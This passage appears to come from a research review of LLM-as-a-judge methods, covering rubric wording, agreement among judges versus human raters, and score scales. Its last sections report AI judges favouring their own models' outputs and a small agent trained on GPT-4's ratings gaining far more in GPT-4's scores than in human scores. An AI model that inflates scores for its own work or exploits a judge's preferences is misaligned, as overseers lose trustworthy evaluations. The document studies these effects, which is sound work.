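*ResearchRubrics* tested two ways of making a criterion more detailed. The measure of agreement was again F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. Nine experts supplied the human verdicts on 303 research reports.

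In the first test, the researchers added a few short examples in brackets to each criterion, such as the name of a study or policy that would satisfy it. These examples are simpler than anchor examples, which include a scored piece of work. Agreement rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on the yes/no scale and by 0.03 to 0.04 on the three-level scale.

In the second test, a language model rewrote each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. Agreement, measured by F1, fell by 0.15 to 0.22, which is between a quarter and a third of its starting value. The paper gives the loss as 15 to 20 per cent, but those are percentage points. On the yes/no scale, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, and guessing would give about 0.50.

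The paper's explanation is that rewriting the criteria changed their meaning and emphasis. For example, a criterion that requires a supporting study might become one that requires a recent, peer-reviewed study with a stated sample size. A judge that applied the longer version correctly would then disagree with experts who had applied the shorter one. If that happened often, the disagreement came from the new text rather than from the judge's failure to follow it. The test apparently used only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the starting figures match that judge's.

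Rewriting a rubric does less harm if it adds no new requirements. In Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote rubrics once, with instructions not to add anything new to measure, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each of three datasets.

*ResearchRubrics* found higher agreement with two levels than with three. The researchers produced the two-level results by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes disagreements between those two verdicts but doesn't make the criterion clearer or easier to apply.

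### Describing the score levels

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of the judge's prompt on a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task. Removing the criteria lowered the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.666 to 0.591. Removing only the sample top-scoring answer lowered it to 0.638, and removing both lowered it to 0.487. The correlation for Llama 3.1 70B fell more in each case, to 0.346 with both removed.

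Describing only the lowest and highest of the five scores worked about as well as describing all five. This is surprising, since one might expect graders to need the most help with the middle scores. The middle descriptions may have been too similar to be useful, or the judge may have been able to infer them from the two ends.

GPT-4o was equally consistent with and without the criteria (Krippendorff's alpha across five repeated scores was 0.91 for both). A developer who tested the rubric only by rerunning the judge would have seen no problem with leaving the criteria out.

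More detailed instructions matter most when a judgement is subjective. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models short, medium and long instructions for rating how positive or how toxic a sentence was. The long version described the score levels and included more examples. The models' agreement with people was 0.96 for positivity at every length, but for toxicity it rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with longer instructions. People also agreed with one another less about toxicity (0.68, against 0.86 for positivity), so there was more ambiguity for the instructions to resolve.

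The same study had the judges decide whether answers to difficult questions matched the correct answer. Detailed instructions cut the share of errors that were too lenient by 28.9 percentage points. But the judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time, so an average judge made about 21 errors in 600 answers, and the reduction amounts to about six of them. Most of the reference verdicts used to identify errors were also the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, and the researchers decided only 47 of the 600 by hand.

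Judges respond to the numbers on a scale as well as to the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels, kept each description the same, and then converted the scores back. The change affected every judge tested to some degree. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found something similar with a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint. Longer instructions reduced the effect.

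Studies differ on the best number of levels for a rubric scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly smaller errors on a decimal scale from 0 to 1 and on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Whether the judge follows the wording

All of this assumes that the judge applies the criterion it is given. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance and scored above 0.8 on some datasets.

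Han and Kim cite this as showing that wording can drive a judge's scores, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If weak models rarely give the correct starting dose of a drug, a classifier can learn to predict "not met" whenever a criterion mentions a starting dose. Bagaria and colleagues say they have not established that the wording causes the verdicts.

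The other two tests are more informative. One kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one response that met it and one that didn't. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. The other kept the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should nearly always have changed, but it did so in only 16.8 per cent of cases for one model's responses and 32.2 per cent for another's. This judge's main problem was that its verdicts depended too little on the criterion's wording, which a clearer rubric can't fix.

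Small models also wrote the responses and the reversed criteria, and some of the reversed criteria were probably not true opposites, even though the researchers checked them. Larger and newer judges should do better, but negative wording can still lead to wrong verdicts. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, a response met one HealthBench criterion only if it did *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, models from 2025 and 2026, both passed a made-up response that contained only such questions. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but its verdict was a pass. "Answers without asking for more information" would be a safer wording, since a "yes" then means that the response did what the criterion describes.

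The rubric's tone may also matter. *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs* compared neutral, encouraging and fault-finding versions of the same rubric, and the neutral one matched expert scores best, at about 74 per cent. The comparison used only ten essays, so this is weak evidence.

### What a narrower criterion leaves out

As in the bike sale, rewriting a criterion to ask about something visible makes it easier to apply but can change what it measures. Suppose graders disagree about whether a support chatbot "shows empathy", so the designers change the criterion to "names the user's feeling". A chatbot that writes "I understand that you feel sad" and then pastes a list of breathing exercises now passes. A chatbot that asks a widower, "Who has been cooking for you since the funeral?" fails because it never mentions grief.

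Agreement between graders can improve while the measurement gets worse. In a hypothetical example, a panel of experienced counsellors reads 100 conversations and finds the chatbot empathetic in 50. The chatbot names the user's feeling in 40 of those and in 25 of the other 50. A human rater and an LLM judge who both check whether the chatbot named a feeling will agree on nearly all 100 conversations. But their verdicts will match the panel's on only 65: the 40 where the chatbot was empathetic and named the feeling, and the 25 where it did neither. An LLM judge asked directly about empathy might match the panel on 75. The direct question would then be the better measure, even though two graders answering it would agree less often.

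Huynh and colleagues' data show this gap in practice. The same three experts gave each instruction-following response an overall score and answered the yes/no questions about it, yet the two rankings had a tau of only about 0.53. Noise and ties explain some of the disagreement, but the yes/no questions also count every requirement equally, and the experts may have thought that some mattered much more than others. GPT-4o also matched the experts' overall ranking better when it gave an overall score (0.54) than when it answered the questions one by one (0.47).

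Splitting a broad quality into several criteria can capture some of what a single narrow criterion misses. For empathy, a rubric might ask whether the chatbot referred to something specific the user had said, and whether it offered advice before the user had finished explaining. This only works if the judge distinguishes between the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria in one popular chatbot benchmark, so the extra criteria added very little information.

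A designer can also keep the broad question alongside the narrow ones and report its scores separately. If chatbots score higher on "names the user's feeling" while experts' overall ratings of empathy stay the same, the narrow criterion is no longer a good measure of empathy.

### Transcripts with many turns

None of the main experiments above scored whole simulated interactions. Huynh and colleagues used essays and single responses, *ResearchRubrics* used reports, and HealthBench contains conversations, but its graders judge one reply. Rao and Callison-Burch included a set of whole dialogues, but the longest text in any of their graded-scale sets was 1,114 words, while VERA-MH's conversations could run to 4,000.

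*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing changes to the rubric. It used 83 transcripts of medical students interviewing fictional patients, and compared a plain prompt with one that told the judge to act as a medical expert. Both prompts used the same eight criteria, so the study tested the framing and not the rubric. The expert prompt raised GPT-4o mini's scores by about 0.27 points on a five-point scale and hardly changed GPT-4o's average. Both models already gave higher scores than people did.

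The judges agreed with one another but not with the two human raters on one of the eight criteria, which asked whether the student's questions "suggest that specific causes or circumstances lead to certain symptoms". The wording leaves open whether the student has to name a possible cause or only ask a question that would help find one. The researchers did not rewrite the criterion and have both people and judges score the transcripts again, which would have tested clarity directly.

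The other evidence from conversations is mixed. In Lu, Jeuring and Gatt's role-play study, adding six rated examples to the prompt improved agreement on overall quality but lowered agreement on whether a reply used the background facts. Revising the weight-discussion checklist improved agreement most on the item that a grader could settle by finding one question.

Results from essays may not carry over to agent simulations. An observable criterion is easy to apply when one line decides it, but in a long conversation the evidence can be in several places and conflict. Suppose an agent gives the correct refund policy in turn 3, contradicts it in turn 11 and corrects itself in turn 18. "States the refund policy correctly" is a clear criterion for a single reply, but to apply it to this transcript, a grader also needs to know whether the first, last or worst statement counts.

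*SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests how models clarify vague or inconsistent scientific requests over several turns. Judges' scores for how well the model sought clarification correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher, but kappa was only about 0.5 on a yes/no criterion about whether the result was grounded in the conversation. Agreement may have been lower on the second criterion because checking it probably means comparing the result with several earlier turns. However, correlation and kappa aren't directly comparable, and the sample had only 80 cases.

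Anchor examples are also harder to provide for simulations. Three sample essays fit easily into a prompt, but three full transcripts could be longer than everything else the judge has to read. Designers can use excerpts instead. These work for a criterion such as whether the agent apologised, but less well for whether it regained the customer's trust, because the excerpt would have to include the moment the agent lost that trust and everything it did afterwards.

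## Whether agreement among LLM judges predicts agreement with people

Testing a revised rubric on long transcripts takes a lot of work, because people may have to score the transcripts again after every change. Having several LLM judges score them instead, or one judge score them several times, can help find problems, since disagreement among the scores usually points to one. But agreement does not show that the rubric is clear, because the judges' scores can all differ from people's in the same way.

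### Repeat runs of one judge

Noise in a judge's own scores limits its agreement with people, just as noise in human scores does. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 scored a chatbot benchmark three times, its scores had an alpha of only 0.265, which would limit its correlation with human scores to roughly 0.5, the square root of 0.265. Two newer judges were consistent when scoring the coherence of news summaries but inconsistent when scoring their fluency.

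High consistency is only weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. Developers can often get it just by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, one small judge scored 97 per cent of responses identically in all three runs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4's nearly constant scores in Bloom's repeat tests likewise show only that its scoring is stable.

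### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim tested the version of the shortcut that uses several judges. If judges disagree because part of a rubric is ambiguous, clarifying that part should bring them closer to each other, and perhaps to people as well. The researchers used three datasets that already had human scores: news summaries, HealthBench's medical conversations, and dialogues in which the speakers draw on background facts. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had five steps:

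1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into clauses that a text could pass or fail. HealthBench's 34 criteria were already in this form.
2. The five judges applied every clause to about a fifth of the texts and gave brief reasons.
3. The researchers calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed about each clause and selected the most disputed ones, 23 in all.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. About half of the new clauses also came with examples of texts that all five judges had passed or failed.
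5. The judges scored the remaining texts with the original and revised rubrics.

As a control, the same editor rewrote 23 other clauses in the same way, to check whether any rewriting would have had the same effect. The editor did not use human scores. Testing the control and three other versions of the rubrics took 129,770 requests to the judges.

| Dataset | Change in alpha among judges | Alpha compared with control | Change in agreement with people |
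|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Dialogues | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset: Kendall's tau, F1 and Spearman's correlation. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Only the change for news summaries met that standard. Given the number of tests, the fall in human agreement on medical conversations could be due to chance.

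On the summaries, alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' scores came no closer to those of the three experts who had scored the same summaries. The interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. Even a gain at the top of the interval would mean that the judges ranked only about one more pair of summaries in every hundred the way the experts did.

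Suppose, for example, that a clause requires a summary to include only important information, and the judges disagree about whether a detail from a politician's earlier career belongs. The editor can rule that such background is important or that it isn't, and either ruling will make the judges agree. But their verdicts don't show which reading the experts intended. If the editor guesses right on some clauses and wrong on others, the effects on agreement with people roughly cancel out. Han and Kim give much the same explanation. They recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

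Two smaller results also count against the shortcut. On all three datasets, rewriting undisputed clauses left the judges slightly closer to people than rewriting disputed ones did, although each difference could be due to chance. On the summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed their scores between runs slightly more often after the revision, even though the five judges agreed with each other more. A developer checking repeat runs of either model would have concluded that the revision made the rubric worse, while one comparing different judges would have concluded that it made the rubric better.

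The results on medical conversations are weaker evidence because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15 per cent of the verdicts and came without examples. Three of the five judges also belong to the same model family as the editor, which may have made it easier to write clauses they would all interpret the same way.

### When judges share a direction that people don't

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, describe this kind of agreement geometrically. Suppose answers to health questions vary in two unrelated qualities, how complete they are and how well they reassure the user. We can draw each grader as an arrow that points at 0° if the grader scores only completeness, at 90° if the grader scores only reassurance, and at 45° if the grader weighs them equally. If both qualities vary by the same amount and the graders make no random errors, the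 correlation between two graders' scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows.

If two judges are at 0° and 20° and two people are at 70° and 90°, the judges correlate with each other at 0.94, and so do the people. But the average correlation between a judge and a person is only 0.33. Combining the two judges gives an arrow at 10°, which correlates with the people's combined score at only 0.34. Adding ten more judges between 0° and 20° would leave the combined arrow somewhere in that range.

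Real scores also contain random error, which widens the angle between any two graders, so a judge's angle is hard to interpret without a human's for comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore left out one person at a time and compared both that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. Their main data were 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, scored by three people and five judges. The table gives the average correlation between individual graders.

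| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the last two criteria, which the study classes as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between judges and people was only 58 and 66 per cent of the level among people. On task quality, which concerns whether an answer met requirements a grader could verify, agreement between judges and people was 88 per cent of that level.

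We can estimate how much of the gap is random error by dividing the correlation between judges and people by the highest value that error alone would allow:

$$\frac{r_{\text{judge, person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge, judge}} \times r_{\text{person, person}}}}.$$

This gives about 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. If random error were the only problem, all three would be close to 1. The judges therefore seem to reward something different from what people reward, and much more so on the last two criteria. The evidence for a contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria is weaker, because the study had only one verifiable criterion. Hallucination also sounds like a question of fact, yet the judges did almost as badly on it as on linguistic acceptability.

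Larger panels helped, but the gains shrank as judges were added. For linguistic acceptability, converting the study's angles to correlations gives about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for the average of five. Mukherjee and colleagues project a limit of about 0.40 for any number of similar judges, compared with 0.43 for one person. For hallucinations, the projected limit is 0.43, compared with 0.44 for one person. They conclude that no panel of these judges would match a person on either criterion. I'd put less weight on that conclusion than on how quickly the gains shrink, because the remaining gaps are small and the limits are extrapolated from five judges.

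The widest gap comes from a second dataset of health advice in three Indian languages, where 14 judges chose the better of two answers or said they weren't sure, rather than giving rubric scores. Kappa was 0.445 among the judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Noisy human labels could explain some of the difference, but the dataset merges its annotators' labels, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other. The individual cases the researchers examined suggest that priorities differed too, with judges tending to reward medical completeness while people also cared about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

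Judges may also share a tendency to overrate polished work. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, describe a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China that Claude and Gemini scored above 9 out of 10. Both models praised the formatting and growth projections but missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, the ban came up and their scores ranged from 3.7 to 9.9. Agreement fell because some judges had noticed a serious flaw.

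The same study found that agreement depends heavily on giving judges a shared rubric. When each judge wrote its own, their scores correlated at about 0.24. Sharing only the names of the criteria, without any description of what to look for, accounted for 62 per cent of total agreement by the paper's estimate.

### Counselling sessions on which experts disagree

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to an agent simulation. Models played both counsellor and client in 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese. Fifteen counselling experts scored the sessions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with eight to ten experts per session. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored every session three times.

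| Criterion | Reliability of a single run (ICC), four judges | Judge's average minus experts' average, four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out reasons for change | 0.85 to 0.96 | −0.1 to +0.8 |
| Partnership | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.0 to +0.8 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.93 | +0.4 to +1.0 |
| Softening resistance to change | 0.33 to 0.66 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 to 0.82 | +1.2 to +1.9 |

On empathy, all four judges were highly reliable, yet all four gave higher scores than the experts. The two criteria with the least reliable scores also have the largest gaps between judges and experts, but a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is inconsistent. ICC is also low when a judge gives nearly every session the same score, even if it repeats those scores in every run. For one group of six sessions, Gemini gave the maximum for overall quality in all three runs, while the experts'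 average was 3.25.

Three of the four judges also got an important comparison wrong. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in two of the three groups of sessions, with minimal instructions in one and a detailed procedure in the other. The experts clearly preferred the detailed version, rating its overall quality 3.22 against 2.39 for the minimal version. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each scored the minimal version about half a point higher, Opus 4.8 scored the two almost equally, and only Gemini agreed with the experts about the order. The average of all four judges put the minimal version ahead, 4.45 to 4.25. In written comments that may explain the difference, experts complained of directive counselling and shallow reflection of feelings, while the judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan.

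The experts barely agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four criteria and only 0.03 on softening resistance. On the first four, even a perfect judge would have an expected correlation of only about 0.5 with one expert. Averaging nine experts' scores raises this to roughly 0.85, so the panel's average is a usable target for those criteria. On softening resistance, the expected correlation with the panel's average is still below 0.5.

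A judge that agreed with such a panel would match the centre of professional opinion, which may not be any one expert's view. The experts had no joint training on the criteria, so some of their disagreement may come from reading the criteria differently, which practice and discussion could reduce. Some may also come from real differences about what good counselling is, and the study can't separate the two.

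The softening resistance criterion has a more basic problem, because the simulated clients resist very little. Graders may have had to decide for themselves how to score a counsellor who had little resistance to handle. All four judges averaged more than 4 on this criterion, while the experts averaged 3.1 and couldn't agree on which sessions were better. A developer looking only at the judges' averages might think the counsellors were good at this. More human scores wouldn't help much, because the sessions need clients who push back.

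Human raters can also be consistent and still be the wrong people to compare judges with. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the crowd workers gave consistent scores, but these depended partly on which article a summary covered and hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they were useless for ranking the systems. Han and Kim used expert scores for the same summaries. If they had used the crowd workers' scores, they would probably have found almost no agreement between judges and people before or after the revision.

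### Evidence that judges' agreement is useful

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used agreement among judges to discard criteria instead of rewriting them. For each criterion, they counted the outputs on which all the judges gave the same verdict. If the judges were unanimous on $a$ of $n$ outputs, the criterion's score was

$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}.$$

With the strictest cut-off, a criterion stayed in the rubric if its score was at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 17 of 20 outputs would score 0.82 and stay, while one with unanimous verdicts on 15 would score 0.73 and be removed. The judges' majority verdict then decided each remaining criterion. On a set of legal tasks, this raised kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

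The gain is large but hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the legal criteria survived the filter. A criterion's score also correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the verdicts on it matched the human labels, so the filter may have worked mainly by removing a few very bad criteria. They say a five-member panel of people and LLMs scored the legal outputs, and if the human members' verdicts went into the filter, the result is partly circular. The study's other gains were on financial reports, where agreement was measured against labels from an LLM, so they don't show whether the filter improves agreement with people.

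Two further studies support the idea that judges disagree most on cases that people also find hard. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, two people disagreed on about 27 per cent of the answers where two judges disagreed, but on only about 3 per cent of those where the judges agreed. However, the judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, which can't be detected by comparing one judge with the other.

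Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ with each other, the panel is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

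independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when they split. A unanimous verdict was therefore much more likely to be right. But truly independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong, and these were wrong in one case out of eleven.

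Panels of LLM judges have had mixed results on simulated conversations. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates patients leaving hospital, adding two leading models to the original judge did not bring the scores closer to physicians' ratings. In Peng and colleagues' emergency-care simulations, majority voting eliminated the "avoidance" label. VERA-MH was more encouraging. All four of its judges agreed closely with the clinicians' consensus, so they must mostly have agreed with one another.

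### Why discarding criteria may work when rewriting them doesn't

Chen and colleagues' gain is compatible with Han and Kim's lack of one, because discarding a criterion doesn't require deciding what it means. Suppose a rubric has 70 undisputed criteria on which the judges match people 90 per cent of the time, and 30 disputed ones on which they match 60 per cent of the time. Overall agreement with people is 81 per cent. Dropping the disputed criteria raises it to 90 per cent without changing any verdicts. Rewriting them instead raises agreement with people only if the new wording moves the judges towards the human interpretation.

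Rewriting a rubric can also make agreement among judges less informative. Before any editing, judges are unanimous partly because the case is easy, and people tend to agree on easy cases too. After an editor rewords the rubric specifically to stop judges from disagreeing, they may be unanimous only because the editor chose one side of their disagreement.

Discarding criteria, like narrowing them, makes the rubric measure less. In a rubric for a crisis chatbot, the filter would almost certainly keep "gives the number of a crisis line", but it might discard "responds to what the user was hinting at", even if clinicians considered that the most important criterion.

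It is safer to use disagreement among the judges to choose which items people should label. In Kohli's data, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and about 251 of those errors were on the 681 items where the judges had split. Having people label only the split items would have caught 90 per cent of the errors with about a third fewer labels. The other 29 errors would have gone unnoticed, and unanimous errors could be much more common on subjective criteria like those in Mukherjee and colleagues' study. People therefore need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well. A hundred would be enough to tell an error rate of 9 per cent from one of 30 per cent.

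The same approach would work for revising a rubric. If judges disagree over whether the neighbour's "Fine, take it" in the bike sale counts as damage to the relationship, the developer can ask several human raters. If the raters agree, the developer can write their answer into the rubric and have people score a fresh set of transcripts with it. If they don't, the developer needs to decide what the criterion should measure before rewording it. Han and Kim recommend combining judges' disagreements with human answers in roughly this way, but they didn't test it.

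## Scores when the judge resembles the agent or helped to train it

A judge that agreed closely with human raters on one set of transcripts can disagree with them on the next, even if the rubric and the judge stay the same. This can happen when the judge and the agent come from the same model family, because the judge may overrate work that resembles its own. It can also happen when developers train an agent on the judge's scores, because the agent's scores from the judge may rise more than its scores from human raters.

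### Separating self-preference from quality

If a judge gives transcripts from its own model an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's transcripts a 7, the judge may be biased, or its model may be the better agent. Having judges from other companies score the same transcripts can help distinguish these explanations. If their averages are also about 8 and 7, quality probably explains the gap.

Researchers can also compare the judge's scores with a reference, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does, or look only at answers known to be wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for a similar model's wrong answers. Without that comparison, a judge that does poorly on hard questions can seem biased towards its own answers.

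Such checks can make an apparent bias disappear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the judge Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the widest margin, but nearly every other judge also rated those selections highly. After accounting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, the study found no remaining self-preference.

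Other studies find a bias that remains after the checks, even with very clear criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes/no criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a reply contains commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient with both gets a ratio of 1.

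On the written instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, most of them only slightly, and only two results were statistically significant. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. This ratio makes the problem look larger than it is, because GPT-5 was right in 97 per cent of its verdicts and both error rates were small. GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than those of other models. When outputs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest group.

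On HealthBench's more subjective medical criteria, GPT-5 favored itself over other models by more than four points out of 100. The reference was the majority verdict of five LLM judges, so this result doesn't show how far GPT-5's scores were from physicians'.

### Eight models judging each other's consultations

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested self-preference on simulated consultations. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, played the physician in 200 scenarios, producing 1,600 conversations. A Mistral model always played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four of them by the physician.

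The same eight models then acted as judges. For each scenario, each judge received all eight conversations in random order, without the physicians' names. It scored each physician from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the conversations from best to worst. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

The main measure, rank bias, is the average rank that the other seven judges gave a conversation minus the rank that its own model gave it. A bias of +1 means that a judge placed its own model's conversation one position higher than the others did. Score bias is the judge's score for its own model's conversation minus the other judges' average score for it. These are the results for the full conversations:

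| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Rivals ranked below its own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.20 | +0.21 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.90 | +0.08 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.80 | +0.63 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.65 | +0.25 | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.47 | −0.14 | 88.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.41 | +0.28 | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.37 | −0.10 | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.11 | +0.14 | 27.5% |

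The last column reflects both a judge's bias toward its own conversation and the quality of that conversation. Claude Opus 5 usually ranked its own conversation first or second, but the other judges also ranked that conversation highly. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own conversation below most of the others, but still higher than the other judges did.

Score bias can mislead in a different way, because it also depends on how strict a judge is with every model. The clearest example comes from a second test, in which the same models answered 620 single questions from doctors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two positions higher, because it was strict overall but less strict with its own answers. If Terra were the only judge in a benchmark, it would lower every model's scores but still give its own answers an advantage over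 the others.

The size of the bias is hard to compare between models because its maximum depends on how highly the other judges rank each model's answers. On the single questions, the other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its rank bias of 0.97 was close to the maximum of about 1.

Conversation length made no clear difference overall. Ansari and colleagues also had the judges rank versions cut off after two, four and six turns. The average rank bias was 0.57 at two turns, 0.53 at four, 0.62 at six and 0.61 at the full eight, and differences that small could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Individual judges changed more between two and eight turns, with the bias rising from 0.77 to 1.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and falling from 1.05 to 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight turns is short for an agent simulation, so the bias could still change in longer ones.

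Two remedies made little difference on the single questions. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced the average rank bias by only 0.09. When they ranked answers on overall quality instead of the five criteria, the bias was 1.26, compared with 1.22 with the rubric. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which is still present without the names.

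The study has no human labels because the physicians' review was incomplete. Its measures therefore compare judges with one another, and a judge that disagreed with the other seven could have been right. But the rankings alone show that the judges, as a group, overrated their own models. The ranks of eight conversations average 4.5 whatever their correct order, and the percentages in the table imply that judges gave their own models' full conversations an average rank of 3.96, about half a position too high. Human labels would be needed to show which judges overrated their own models.

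Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of this problem, but judges from different families can still share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Not every pairing will show a bias, though. VERA-MH's small check found no clear sign that GPT-4o favoured its own conversations.

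### A small model trained on GPT-4's ratings

The early evidence on training comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *SOTOPIA-π*. They used GPT-4's ratings to choose data for training a small model, Mistral-7B, to do better at the role-plays in *SOTOPIA*. GPT-4 rated goal completion, the criterion on which it had agreed best with people in the original study.

The training had two steps. First, two copies of GPT-4 acted out new scenarios, and the researchers trained Mistral to imitate the conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. Then Mistral played both characters, and they trained it on the highest-rated 20% of those conversations. They also tried the second step alone.

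GPT-4 and human raters then scored goal completion in 28 conversations per agent, all on scenarios the original study had identified as hard. GPT-3.5 played the other character each time.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
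| Trained to imitate GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both steps | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The fully trained model was 0.18 points behind GPT-4 when GPT-4 did the scoring and 0.96 behind when people did. Training raised the model's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's scoring, but by 1.40 in human scoring.

With 28 conversations per agent, these figures are imprecise. The gap between the trained model and GPT-4 in human scores could be due to chance (p = 0.213), and so could the fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58. The near-tie in GPT-4's scores was also partly luck, since on a larger set of 140 hard conversations GPT-4 scored the trained model 5.34 and itself 5.92. Across all scenarios, however, the two tied at 7.62.

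It is also unclear whether training on the ratings caused the extra leniency. Most of it appeared when Mistral learned to imitate GPT-4, which was also the judge, so self-preference could have contributed. But GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64 points, and those conversations should resemble its style at least as closely as Mistral's imitation did. The most likely explanation may be that Mistral learned the features GPT-4 associates with success more easily than it learned how to reach the goal, but the experiment can't confirm this.

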